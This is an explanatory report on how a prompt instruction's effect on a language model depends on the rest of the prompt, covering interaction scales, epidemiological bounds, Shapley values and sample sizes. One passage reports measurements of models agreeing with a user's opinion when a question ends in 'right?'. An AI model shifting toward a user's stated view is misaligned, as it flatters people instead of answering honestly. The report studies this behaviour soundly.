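# Compositional effects in prompting: instructions whose effect depends on the rest of the prompt

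## What it means for an instruction to depend on the rest of the prompt

An instruction has a compositional effect when the size or direction of its effect on a language model's behaviour depends on what else the prompt contains. A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), the software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, and this repeats until the answer is complete. The prompt is the text the model starts from. In most products it has at least two authors. The developer writes a system prompt, placed before the conversation, to set how the model should behave, and the user types a question. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, describe system prompts as practitioners' main means of controlling a model.

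In this report, an instruction is a sentence or short passage in the prompt that tells the model to do, avoid or consider something, such as "say when you are unsure". The framework is the rest of the prompt, including the role, goals, rules, tools, examples and other instructions. What counts as framework depends on which instruction is being studied, so anyone studying the rule "answer in one line" would count the sentence about being unsure as part of the framework. Developers often revise long prompts a sentence at a time, and a sentence that passed a test by itself may have a different effect in the product. A later section describes an incident at Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that involved one line added to a system prompt.

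Since each answer is a random draw, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) asked 44 models to pick a word, four times each. Of these models, 27 answered "serendipity" at least once, and the word made up 41% of all answers. A single run of a model would have shown only whether it gave that word once. A claim about what an instruction does is therefore a claim about rates, meaning how often a behaviour occurs over many runs with the instruction and how often without it. A small number of runs gives a poor estimate of these rates. In 20 runs, the difference between a rate of 10% and a rate of 20% is only two answers.

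### Four conditions and four patterns

Testing whether an instruction depends on its framework requires measuring how often the behaviour occurs in four conditions: with neither part, with the instruction alone, with the framework alone, and with both. All four include the user's question.

Suppose a developer adds "say when you are unsure" to a longer system prompt for a customer-service assistant, then measures the share of answers to hard questions that express uncertainty. The rates below are invented.

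| Pattern | Neither | Instruction alone | Framework alone | Both | Effect of the instruction without and with the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | +10 and +10 points |
| Saturating | 10% | 60% | 60% | 65% | +50 and +5 points |
| Gated | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 0 and +50 points |
| Reversed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 30% | +20 and −20 points |

In the additive pattern, the sentence adds ten points to the rate with or without the framework, so the developer could have predicted the last rate from the first three. In the saturating pattern, either part alone produces most of the effect, so adding the other changes little. The gated pattern is the extreme case of dependence, in which the sentence has no effect without the framework. The reversed pattern could arise if the framework already contained a detailed scheme for flagging doubt and the extra sentence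 drew the model away from it.

Partial tests confuse these cases. A developer who deletes the sentence from a finished prompt compares only the last two rates. In the gated case the loss is 50 points, but it would be the same if the sentence worked equally well by itself. A developer who tests the sentence only alone sees no effect and may discard something the finished prompt needs. These patterns are in percentage points, and a different scale can change the conclusion, especially near 0% and 100%, as the next section explains. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) has an example near 100%. Leading models scored 97% to 99% on questions from the American law school admission test with no prompt, with an expert persona and with a fixed answer format. With so little room for improvement, such a test can reveal almost nothing about whether a persona strengthens another instruction.

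### Five ways dependence can arise

The following routes are things to look for. The four rates alone are not enough to identify which route is operating, and several may operate at once.

An instruction may refer to something defined only elsewhere in the prompt. "Mark doubtful answers amber" is of little use if no other passage explains what amber stands for or which answers count as doubtful.

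An instruction may also require a tool, which is a function that the model can call to fetch data. For example, the model needs one to follow "Check the customer's record before you answer", and the developer supplies it in the framework. Without the tool, the model cannot check the record, even if it writes that it has.

The rest of the prompt can change how a model reads an instruction. "Say when you are unsure" plausibly means one thing in a prompt about medical triage and another in a prompt for a quiz game. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of prompting on this idea. In its experiment, three small models judged the same pairs of sentences under prompts that stressed support, contradiction or missing information, and their judgements changed measurably with the prompt. This supports the claim that the surrounding prompt alters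 how a model reads a sentence. The experiment did not separately add and remove an instruction within each prompt, so it leaves open whether the altered reading changes the instruction's effect.

Other instructions may compete with the one under study or set the order in which the model works. A rule to answer in a single word leaves no room for the model to admit doubt. A rule to select evidence before giving a verdict, which Kim and colleagues used in a claim-checking task, could make the model more likely to admit doubt, because any gaps in the evidence would already be visible in its output when it reached the verdict.

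Finally, small separate effects can cross a threshold together even if neither alters the other. For example, a model might always give the likelier of two answers and start with a 20% probability of admitting doubt. If the instruction and the framework each add 20 points, the probability is 40% with either alone and 60% with both, so the model admits doubt only when both are present. The visible behaviour is gated, although the underlying probabilities are additive. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) documents this kind of accumulation, in which many small cues add up almost linearly on the log-odds scale, where the step from 1% to 2% counts about as much as the step from 33% to 50%. Accumulation has limits, however. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026), repeating an assertion in the prompt changed some answers but not others, and in some cases further repetition eventually made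 no difference.

### The meanings of "compositional"

In linguistics, "compositional" has an older and nearly opposite meaning. According to the principle of compositionality, which philosophers commonly credit to Gottlob Frege, the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) sets out the principle's many versions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* explains that, as a consequence, the meaning of a sentence in a compositional language cannot depend directly on things said earlier in the conversation. In prompting, an effect is compositional when it does depend on the surrounding text. The two ideas are compatible because the principle concerns what a sentence means, while the effect concerns what a model does after processing it.

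The closest parallel comes from genetics, where William Bateson coined the term "epistasis" in 1909 (Zhang, 2017, *Epistasis Analysis Goes Genome-Wide*). *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* defines it broadly as the dependence of a mutation's effect on its genetic context. Zhang's example is synthetic lethality, in which an organism survives the deletion of either of two genes but dies if both are deleted. A simple explanation is that each gene can do the other's job. Synthetic lethality follows the gated pattern, with deletions corresponding to prompt parts and death to an admission of doubt. "Compositional epistasis" is the narrower case in which a variant at one place in the genome masks the effect of a variant at another. *How to increase our belief in discovered statistical interactions* cautions that this kind of masking is not equivalent to an interaction in a statistical model.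 The caution applies to prompts too, because a gap between the joint rate and the sum of the separate effects does not establish that one sentence switches another on.

Some papers on language models use "additive compositionality" for effects that simply sum. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, tested 552 models under essentially the four conditions: the original prompt, the prompt followed by "Let's think step by step", the prompt written twice, and both changes together. They measured how each change shifted the probabilities that the models assign to fixed responses. The sum of the two separate shifts predicted the joint shift well, with a correlation of 0.987 across models for the average log-probability. Correlation is a lenient test, since it would be just as high if the joint effect were always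 half the sum. They also report a median prediction error of about 6%, but this is relative to a length that includes each model's distance from the average model, not to the shift alone. They tested only these two changes and leave open whether others add up as closely.

### From prompt sensitivity to combinations

Research on this dependence grew out of work on prompt sensitivity, the tendency of a model's output to change with wording or layout that should not matter. The problem became widely visible with OpenAI's GPT-3, which users steered by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. According to the review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), GPT-3's performance varied drastically with phrasing and the order of the examples. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) lists later findings that outputs depended on the choice and order of examples, the definitions of the answer labels and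 the phrasing of the task.

In *Deconstructing In-Context Learning*, Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues (2024) added, removed or corrupted parts of a prompt. The full prompt had a task instruction at the top, four demonstrations (worked examples, each an input with its label), and a short inline instruction after every input, including the test item. They tested ten models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on ten datasets, with 100 test items each. Instructions helped even when the researchers had replaced them with random words, a result that drew attention.

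That result holds for the small models but not for the largest. GPT2-xl, the smallest, averaged 28.1 with demonstrations alone, 40.7 with real instructions added and 40.4 with random words in their place. Random words did not help Llama-2-70B, which averaged 49.1 with demonstrations alone, 64.5 with real instructions and 48.2 with random words, so its whole gain came from the instructions' meaning.

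The study also tested all four combinations of instructions and demonstrations. GPT2-xl scored 0.9 with neither, 1.6 with instructions alone, 28.1 with demonstrations alone and 40.7 with both, so the instructions added 0.7 points without demonstrations and 12.6 with them. This resembles gating, but without demonstrations the model scored so close to zero that a useful instruction might not have shown an effect. The comparison is also uneven, because the full prompt repeats the inline instruction after each demonstration and the instruction-only prompt contains it once. The task instruction appears once in both prompts, so it gives a fairer test. Alone, it lowered the score of OPT-30B, a mid-sized model, from 4.4 to 1.2, but when added to the demonstrations it raised the score from 38.3 to 40.9. The pattern was the same in all four models for which the study reports these scores, although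 the losses also occurred near zero.

The inline instruction changed scores more when they were well above the floor. Llama-2-70B scored 55.9 with the task instruction and plain demonstrations. Adding the inline instruction after the test item alone cut this to 35.1, and adding it after one demonstration as well raised it to 62.0. Shivagunde and colleagues attribute the recovery to repeated text. The results fit another explanation equally well, that the model continues whatever pattern the demonstrations set and an inline instruction that appears only at the end breaks it. Shivagunde and colleagues report no prompt with the inline instruction after a demonstration but not after the test item.

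Later work has tested the effects of repetition, length and meaning separately. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) wrote the entire prompt twice for seven commercial models asked not to reason before answering. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and fell significantly in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. When the models were asked to think step by step, 22 of 28 comparisons showed no significant difference. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found little effect from repeating only the system prompt. Duplicating the default system prompt raised the small model Qwen3-4B's score on a test of tool use from 22.9 to 23.6, within the run-to-run variation of up to 3%. Adding two relevant instructions raised it to 36.0. Each figure comes from a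 single run, but a gain of 13 points is well beyond that variation.

"Corrupted" text can also retain more information than a human reader would expect. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on unnatural-looking versions of instructions with models trained on the natural originals. The models trained on the unnatural versions won 48.82% of head-to-head comparisons on average, while models trained on random or empty instructions did far worse. The random words in the 2024 study are therefore an extreme form of corruption, and the study's results do not extend to every garbled instruction.

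Part of the sensitivity in older reports came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. Gemma-2's accuracy on one science benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates under conventional scoring, but only 0.005 when a second model judged whether each answer was right in substance. However, a stable average can hide changes in individual answers that cancel out. In the paper's human check on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, annotators found that all 12 templates led to the same verdict (right or wrong) for only 52% of the sampled questions.

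Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured the joint effects of words on a model's answers. In the idiom "green hand", for example, the two words together mean a beginner, which neither means alone. The researchers masked words in every combination, computed how much each group jointly contributed to the score of the correct answer, and repeated the calculation after trivial edits to the template, such as changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS". Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strong joint effects changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Across 50 open models, larger size, instruction training and examples in the prompt all reduced the instability, mainly for groups of few words; groups of many words remained unstable. The groups consisted of words from questions and answer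 options, so it is unclear how far the result applies to whole instructions.

Newer models still have this problem. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* finds that sensitivity now appears more in output formats, available tools and the structure of a conversation. Single words still matter. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how often models agree with a user's opinion when the question ends in "right?". Under one wording, adding "right?" raised agreement by 7 points in Claude 3 Haiku, an early model from Anthropic, and lowered it by 39 points in the recent Sonnet 5.5.

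## How to tell a compositional effect from effects that add up

To show that an instruction's effect depends on its framework, a researcher needs the four measured rates and a prediction of the joint rate. The prediction comes from a null model, which assumes that neither part alters the other's effect. The interaction is the gap between the measured joint rate and the predicted one. Several null models are in common use, and they can give different predictions for the same data.

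Below, p00 is the rate of the behaviour with neither part, p10 the rate with the instruction alone, p01 the rate with the framework alone, and p11 the rate with both.

### Three predictions of the joint rate

The simplest null model adds percentage points. The instruction alone changes the rate by p10 − p00 and the framework alone by p01 − p00, so the predicted joint rate is p10 + p01 − p00. Subtracting this from the measured joint rate gives the interaction on the probability scale:

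p11 − p10 − p01 + p00

The same expression is the instruction's effect with the framework (p11 − p01) minus its effect without it (p10 − p00). Adding effects assumes that the instruction changes the same number of answers per hundred whatever the starting rate. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014), an introduction for epidemiologists, recommends always reporting this difference because it shows how many outcomes change. In one of its examples, a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. The drug multiplies the rate by 2.5 in both groups, but a hundred doses cure three more people in the first and six more in the second. A developer who wants to know how many more answers will express doubt has the same reason to use percentage points. However, adding effects can predict a rate above 100%.

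The second null model adds effects on the log-odds scale. The odds of a behaviour are its probability divided by the probability that it does not occur, so a rate of 20% has odds of 0.25. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so this null model assumes that each prompt part multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. It predicts that the joint odds equal the odds with the instruction alone, times the odds with the framework alone, divided by the odds with neither. The scale suits language models because they compute a score for every candidate token, and the standard conversion from scores to probabilities makes the log-odds between two tokens equal to the difference between their scores. If two prompt parts each add a fixed amount to that difference, their effects add in log-odds. However, a behaviour such as admitting doubt can be worded in many ways, so for most behaviours of interest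 the scale is a sensible default, but the architecture does not guarantee that effects add on it. Logistic regression uses the same scale, as does a UK AI Security Institute analysis described in a later section.

The third null model treats the two parts as independent causes. Each part has some chance of triggering the behaviour by its own route, the model also has a background chance of p00, and the behaviour fails to occur only if every route fails. The chance that the instruction's route fails is (1 − p10)/(1 − p00), and the framework's is (1 − p01)/(1 − p00). Multiplying both by the background chance of failure, 1 − p00, and subtracting from 1 gives the predicted joint rate:

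1 − (1 − p10)(1 − p01)/(1 − p00)

*A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions* calls this model "multiplicative in the complement of the effect" because it multiplies the probabilities that the behaviour does not occur. The model suits prompt parts that each raise the rate of the behaviour. A part that suppresses the behaviour is not a cause in this sense, so the formula can't be interpreted in terms of causes when the prompt contains one.

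Applied to the four invented patterns from the previous section, the three models predict these joint rates:

| Pattern | Neither, instruction, framework | Adding points | Adding log-odds | Independent causes | Measured with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10%, 20%, 30% | 40% | 49% | 38% | 40% |
| Saturating | 10%, 60%, 60% | 110% | 95% | 82% | 65% |
| Gated | 10%, 10%, 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
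| Reversed | 10%, 30%, 50% | 70% | 79% | 61% | 30% |

In the pattern labelled additive, the effects of the two parts add up only when measured in percentage points. Their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects in log-odds, and slightly larger than the effect predicted for independent causes. The other three patterns depart from every prediction in the same direction.

### Two worked examples

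Suppose first that the rates are 2% with neither part, 3% with the instruction, 4% with the framework and 60% with both. Adding the effects in percentage points gives a predicted joint rate of 3 + 4 − 2 = 5%, which is 55 points too low. To add them in log-odds, we convert the first three rates to odds, which are 2/98 = 0.0204, 3/97 = 0.0309 and 4/96 = 0.0417. The predicted joint odds are then 0.0309 × 0.0417 / 0.0204 = 0.063, or a rate of 0.063/1.063, about 6%. If the two parts act as independent causes, the predicted rate is 1 − (0.97 × 0.96)/0.98, or 5%. The choice of scale does not matter here, because all three predictions are near 5% and the measured rate is 60%. For additive log-odds to produce 60%, the rate with the instruction alone would have to be 42% instead of 3%.

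Now suppose that the rates are 2% with neither the instruction nor the framework, 10% with the instruction alone, 12% with the framework alone and 45% with both. Adding the percentage-point increases predicts 20% for both, which leaves a surplus of 25 points, and treating the two as independent causes predicts 1 − (0.90 × 0.88)/0.98, or 19%. Either comparison suggests strong synergy. But multiplying odds predicts joint odds of 0.111 × 0.136 / 0.0204 = 0.742, or a rate of 43%, which leaves a surplus of only two points. Multiplying rates instead of odds would even show a shortfall, because the instruction multiplies the rate by five and the framework multiplies it by six, which predicts 30 × 2%, or 60%.

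This also happens in real data. VanderWeele and Knol cite a 1986 study of smoking and asbestos in which the lung cancer rate was 0.11% with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The rate with both is about three times the 1.5% predicted by adding the two increases in percentage points, but below the 5.8% predicted by multiplying the two relative risks.

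If two factors both have an effect, their effects cannot both add exactly in points and multiply exactly, so at least one of those scales will show an interaction. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction "on some scale" establishes only that both factors do something. The sign of the interaction can also depend on the scale. In a 2017 post on the statistics blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn discusses a much-cited economics result that the sign of an interaction in a logistic regression need not match the sign of its effect on the outcome. For example, suppose the rate is 50% with neither factor, 80% with either one alone and 95% with both. If the effects added in log-odds, the rate with both would be 94%, so the interaction is slightly positive on that scale. If they added in points, it would be 110%, so the interaction is −15 points.

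The effects differ on every scale, however, if an instruction has no effect without the framework and some effect within it, or if it raises the rate in one setting and lowers it in the other. VanderWeele and Knol call the first case, which corresponds to the gated pattern, a pure interaction. They call the second, which corresponds to the reversed pattern, a qualitative or crossover interaction. Their example of a pure interaction is a genetic variant that appears to affect lung cancer only in smokers. In a study of about 3,300 people, the variant alone accounted for 0.8% of the joint effect of variant and smoking, smoking alone for 51% and the interaction for 48%. The 95% confidence interval for the variant's share ran from −6% to 8%. In practice, "no effect" usually means an estimate like this one, close to zero with an interval that includes zero.

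For everything in between, the scale should depend on the question. Points suit a developer deciding whether to keep a sentence in a prompt, while log-odds suit a researcher asking whether two parts contribute separately to the model's preference for one answer. Researchers who choose the scale after seeing the rates can pick whichever gives the more interesting result, so it is safer to choose it beforehand and to publish all four rates so that readers can calculate the effect on other scales.

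Averaging over questions can also make effects that add up in log-odds look as if they interact. Suppose that half the questions in a test never produce the behaviour. In the other half, each of two prompt parts multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the rate from 1.2% to 10% with either part and to 50% with both. The effects add exactly in log-odds on every question that responds. Across the whole test, the rates are 0.6% with neither part, 5% with either and 25% with both. Additive log-odds would predict 31% with both, so the parts seem to interfere with each other. A statistical model that gives each question its own starting rate reduces this problem. The problem does not arise when effects are measured in percentage points, because the interaction calculated from the average rates then equals the average of the interactions on individual questions.

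### Floors and ceilings

The choice of scale matters most when rates are close to 0% or 100%. An instruction that triples the odds moves a rate of 1% to 2.9%, a rate of 50% to 75%, and a rate of 97% to 99%. If a framework raises the rate from 1% to 50%, this instruction adds about 2 points without the framework and 25 points with it. The effect looks gated when measured in points, although the instruction triples the odds in both settings. A framework that raises the rate to 97% would make the same instruction look redundant.

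Small samples also make the two kinds of effect harder to tell apart. With 20 runs per condition and true rates of 1% and 2.9%, there is a 45% chance that the behaviour never appears in either condition, so a researcher could easily report that the instruction "does nothing on its own". Zero occurrences in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. With zero occurrences in 100 runs, that limit falls to about 3%, and in 1,000 runs to about 0.3%.

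Using log-odds does not remove the problem, because near the floor they are very sensitive to the starting rate. In the first worked example, additive log-odds predicted 6%, but the measured rate was 60%. If the rate with neither part were 0.1% instead of 2%, the prediction would be 56% and the interaction would nearly vanish. In a hundred runs, these two starting rates differ by about two answers, so the claim that this example is an interaction on every scale depends on measuring the 2% accurately.

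It helps to choose questions whose rates stay well away from 0% and 100%. A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can also record the probability of an answer directly, which can reveal a shift from 1% to 3% that a small sample of answers would miss.

### Cases that need both parts

An interaction describes rates, but a developer may want to know whether there are particular cases in which the behaviour occurs with both parts and would not have occurred with only one or neither. For prompts, a case can be one question with one set of random draws. Each case then has four outcomes, one under each version of the prompt.

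The four rates put a lower limit on how many such cases there are. Take all the cases in which the behaviour occurs with both parts present. Some of them would also show it with the instruction alone, the framework alone or neither. These can make up at most p10 + p01 + p00 of all cases, and that only if no case shows the behaviour under two of the three smaller prompts. The remainder need both parts, so their share is at least

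p11 − p10 − p01 − p00

This is 60 − 3 − 4 − 2 = 51% of all cases in the first worked example and 45 − 10 − 12 − 2 = 21% in the second.

This reasoning comes from epidemiology. Kenneth Rothman described a disease as the product of several possible mechanisms, or "sufficient causes", each a set of components that together bring it about. Building on that model, VanderWeele and Knol say there is a sufficient-cause interaction when some individuals would have the outcome with both exposures but not with just one. The test is p11 − p10 − p01 > 0. An "epistatic" or "singular" interaction, which corresponds to compositional epistasis in genetics, also requires that these individuals would not have the outcome if they had neither exposure, so its test also subtracts p00. They apply this to diarrhoea in people infected with rotavirus, the parasite *Giardia*, or both. Compared with people who had neither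 infection, the risk was 2.63 times as high with rotavirus alone, 1.13 times with *Giardia* alone and 10.72 times with both. Since 10.72 is well above 2.63 + 1.13 + 1, some people apparently fell ill only because they had both infections, assuming that the study had dealt with other differences between the groups.

If neither part ever suppresses the behaviour, every case that shows it with neither part present also shows it under the other three prompts. The minimum share then rises to p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, the ordinary interaction in percentage points, which is 55% and 25% in the two examples. The assumption that neither part suppresses the behaviour is strong for prompts, because an added sentence can cause the behaviour in some answers and suppress it in others.

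A figure of zero or below does not show whether any cases need both parts. For example, the additive pattern of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% gives −20%, which is compatible with many cases needing both parts and with none. *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* counts nine classes of mechanism for two causes. Four observed rates are too few to determine the exact share of cases that need both parts, so the method gives limits rather than estimates.

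In the second worked example, the joint rate is almost exactly what additive log-odds predict, yet at least 21% of cases need both parts. Even if the joint rate were the predicted 42.6%, the minimum would still be 18.6%. Both findings can hold because, as in the previous section's threshold example, two contributions can be enough together but not separately, without either changing the other. So if removing either sentence makes an answer disappear, that doesn't show that one sentence switches the other on.

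VanderWeele and Knol make the same point with a disease that develops in two stages, each with a 1% chance of occurring. One exposure raises the chance of the first stage to 2%, the other raises the chance of the second to 5%, and neither affects the other's stage. The disease rate is then 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% with the first, 0.05% with the second and 0.10% with both, so at least 0.02% of people need both exposures to fall ill. A similar case in prompting would be a model that has to detect a gap in the evidence and then report it, where one sentence helps it detect the gap and another encourages it to report what it detects. VanderWeele and Knol also describe two genetic variants that each stop the production of a different protein, where the disease occurs only if both proteins are missing. Both variants are necessary, but the missing proteins cannot physically interact. Deciding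 whether two sentences combine inside a model requires other evidence, such as the internal measurements covered in a later section.

#### What prompts allow that patients do not

Epidemiologists have to reason indirectly because they observe each person under only one combination of exposures. For example, they can't observe the same life both with and without smoking. *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) extends the tests to any number of causes, assuming that each person has a fixed outcome under every combination of exposures.

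A researcher can run the same question under all four prompts as often as the budget allows. If the software always picks the most likely token, each prompt gives essentially one answer per question, so the researcher can directly count the questions that need both parts. If tokens are sampled at random, one run under each prompt shows the four outcomes of a single case only if all four runs use the same random numbers. The lower limit still holds, because it depends only on the rates and not on how runs are matched. The researcher can also calculate this limit for each question, count negative values as zero and take the average, which can be higher than the overall figure but never lower. With few runs per question, however, noise alone produces some positive values, so this version needs many repetitions.

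The researcher also decides which prompts contain which parts, so they can add and remove both parts in a single setting. If they instead compared one instruction across two existing products, the instruction's effect might differ because the products have different users, tools or model versions. VanderWeele and Knol give a similar example from medicine, where a drug's effect might differ by hair colour only because hair colour goes along with some gene. Dyeing a patient's hair would then not change the drug's effect.

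The researcher still has to decide what "removing" a sentence from the prompt means. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods that divide a model's output among its inputs. They conclude that every method relies on assumptions, and they highlight the choice of what counts as an absent input. For a prompt, the researcher can delete the sentence, replace it with filler of the same length, or replace it with a neutral sentence. This choice can change the result. In the experiment by Shivagunde and colleagues, instructions helped GPT2-xl considerably compared with a prompt without them, but hardly at all compared with random words. Each comparison measures a different effect, so all four conditions should remove sentences in the same way.

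### Three or more parts

With three parts there are eight versions of the prompt, and the interaction formula extends by alternating signs. Write v(ABC) for the rate with parts A, B and C all present, v(AB) for the rate with only A and B, and v(0) for the rate with none. The interaction specific to all three is

v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(0)

Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend. A group's dividend is the effect that its members and smaller subgroups don't already account for. For a single part, it is the effect of that part alone, and for two parts, it is the interaction in points. The starting rate plus the dividends of all groups equals the rate for the full prompt. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) uses the same formula under its mathematical name, the Möbius transform, and describes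 it as a principled way to isolate pure interactions.

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, describe a game in which three players score 1, 2 and 4 alone. Players 1 and 2 together score 3, players 1 and 3 score 5, players 2 and 3 score 7, and all three score 8. The first two pairs score exactly the sum of their members' scores. Players 2 and 3 score one more than their sum, so their dividend is 1. The dividend for all three is 8 − 3 − 5 − 7 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 0. Every group's score is therefore the sum of its members' individual scores, plus 1 if it includes both players 2 and 3.

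If a prompt can include a role, a rule and a tool, and the rate is 60% with all three and 10% in the other seven conditions, the dividends for single parts and pairs are all zero and the dividend for the three together is 50 points. A researcher who tested the parts only singly and in pairs would find no effect. The number of dividends doubles with every added part, so ten parts would require 1,024 versions of the prompt. Some experiments, such as one on the components of an agent in a later section, keep the number of parts small enough to test them together. Screening designs, also covered later, test only some of the combinations. The scale problem also applies here, since replacing rates with log-odds in the formula can change which dividends are large.

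Because so many numbers are hard to read, researchers often summarise them with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It gives each part a single figure: the average change that the part makes when it joins the prompt, taken over every order in which the parts could join. With two parts, the instruction's value is the mean of its effect without the framework and its effect within it:

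½[(p10 − p00) + (p11 − p01)]

*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) gives an equivalent rule that makes the weakness clear. The rule divides each interaction equally among the parts involved, so a part's Shapley value is its own dividend, plus half of every pair dividend that involves it, a third of every three-way dividend, and so on.

This sharing can hide a gated effect completely. If the rate is 10% with neither the instruction nor the framework and 60% with both, the instruction's Shapley value is 25 points whether the rate with either one alone is 10%, 35% or 60%. In the first case the instruction works only within the framework, in the second it adds 25 points with or without the framework, and in the third either part is enough. Deleting the instruction from the finished prompt would lower the rate by 50, 25 and 0 points respectively. In the reversed pattern, where the instruction adds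 20 points alone and removes 20 within the framework, its Shapley value is zero, as if it had no effect. And if a 50-point effect required all ten parts of a long prompt, each part would receive 5 points, and the result would look like ten small separate contributions.

Enouen and Liu prove a general version of this for SHAP, a widely used method that applies Shapley values to the inputs of machine-learning models. They show that SHAP can reliably answer questions about how a model works only where the inputs do not interact. They suggest checking how well an additive model reproduces the original. For prompts, that means adding up the separate effects to predict the rate for each tested combination, then measuring the errors. Baniecki and colleagues instead report the interactions separately. Their example is the function x₁ + x₁x₂², in which the second input has no effect while the first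 is zero. The second input's Shapley value is nevertheless half of the joint term. Their method divides each input's score into the part due to that input alone and the parts that depend on each other input, which shows that the second input contributes nothing by itself. With more than two inputs, the method still counts interactions among larger groups as interactions between pairs.

### How many runs an interaction needs

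An interaction is calculated from four measured rates, so it includes the random error in all four. With n runs per condition and all rates near 50%, each rate has a standard error (its typical random error) of 0.5/√n, and the interaction has a standard error of 1/√n. The interaction's 95% margin of error is about twice its standard error. The main effect, which is the instruction's average effect across both settings, has half that margin because it compares two averages that each use half of all the runs.

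| Runs per condition | Total runs | 95% margin on the main effect | 95% margin on the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | ±22 points | ±44 points |
| 100 | 400 | ±10 points | ±20 points |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | ±3 points | ±6 points |

Rates near 0% or 100% vary less, so the margins in points are smaller. In the first worked example, the margin at 20 runs per condition is about 25 points, so an interaction of 55 points would be clearly detectable. In the second, the margin is about 30 points, more than the 25-point surplus, so the experiment would need closer to 100 runs per condition. An 80% chance of distinguishing its measured 45% from the 43% that additive log-odds predict would require around 60,000 runs per condition, mostly because the 2% starting rate is uncertain. Interactions among three parts are noisier than those between two, with a margin of 28 points at 100 runs per condition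 when rates are near 50%.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, gives a second reason why small interactions take so much data to detect. The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect. Suppose the interaction is also half as large, as when an instruction adds 25 points in one setting and 15 in the other, for an average of 20 and a difference of 10. The ratio of the interaction to its standard error is then a quarter of the main effect's ratio. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times the data. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction, and the interaction estimates that reached statistical significance would be, on average, more than three times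 too large.

The figure of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction. By Gelman's arithmetic, effects of 30 and 10 points require four times as much data as the main effect, and effects of 40 and 0 require no more than the main effect. A gated effect is therefore easier to detect than a partial weakening of the same effect. A reversed effect is easier still, since effects of 20 and −20 points differ by 40 points and effects of 20 and 0 by only 20. Size also explains an apparent disagreement with MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a set of simulations from a brain-research unit in Cambridge, which finds interactions in balanced experiments just as easy to detect as main effects. The simulations give both main effects and the interaction a standardised size of 1. Those settings imply the same average in three conditions and a higher one in the fourth, which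 is the gated pattern and matches Gelman's case of 40 and 0.

Developers often start by comparing the finished prompt with and without one sentence. Showing that the sentence's effect depends on the framework takes two more conditions and more runs in each. Data Colada works through the equivalent problem in psychology. If the first study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a four-condition follow-up with the same number of participants per condition has a 51% chance of detecting a change in that effect, even if the effect disappears entirely in the new setting. If the effect falls by 70% instead, the follow-up needs four times as many participants per condition, so a first study with 100 participants in total would call for a second with 800.

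The same post describes the mistake of treating one significant result and one non-significant result as proof that the two differ. Suppose that, with 100 runs per condition, an instruction raises a rate from 40% to 50% alone and from 45% to 60% within a framework. Each effect has a margin of error of about 14 points, so only the second is significant. But the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, is 5 points with a margin of 19, so these results don't show that the instruction works only within the framework.

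Using the same questions in all four conditions makes an effect easier to detect with the same number of runs, because differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel. In the MRC CBU simulations, measuring the same subjects in every condition raised the chance of detecting an effect from about 35% to about 60%, given a correlation of 0.5 between measurements. Repeating a few questions many times doesn't replace testing more questions, because a thousand runs spread over ten questions give precise rates for those ten but little evidence about others.

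Testing more combinations for interactions also makes a false positive more likely. A prompt with ten parts contains 45 pairs, and testing each at the usual 5% level would turn up about two interactions even if none existed. VanderWeele and Knol describe two remedies for the same problem in medicine: dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, or using knowledge of the subject to choose a few combinations to test in advance.

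## Studies that add or remove one part at a time

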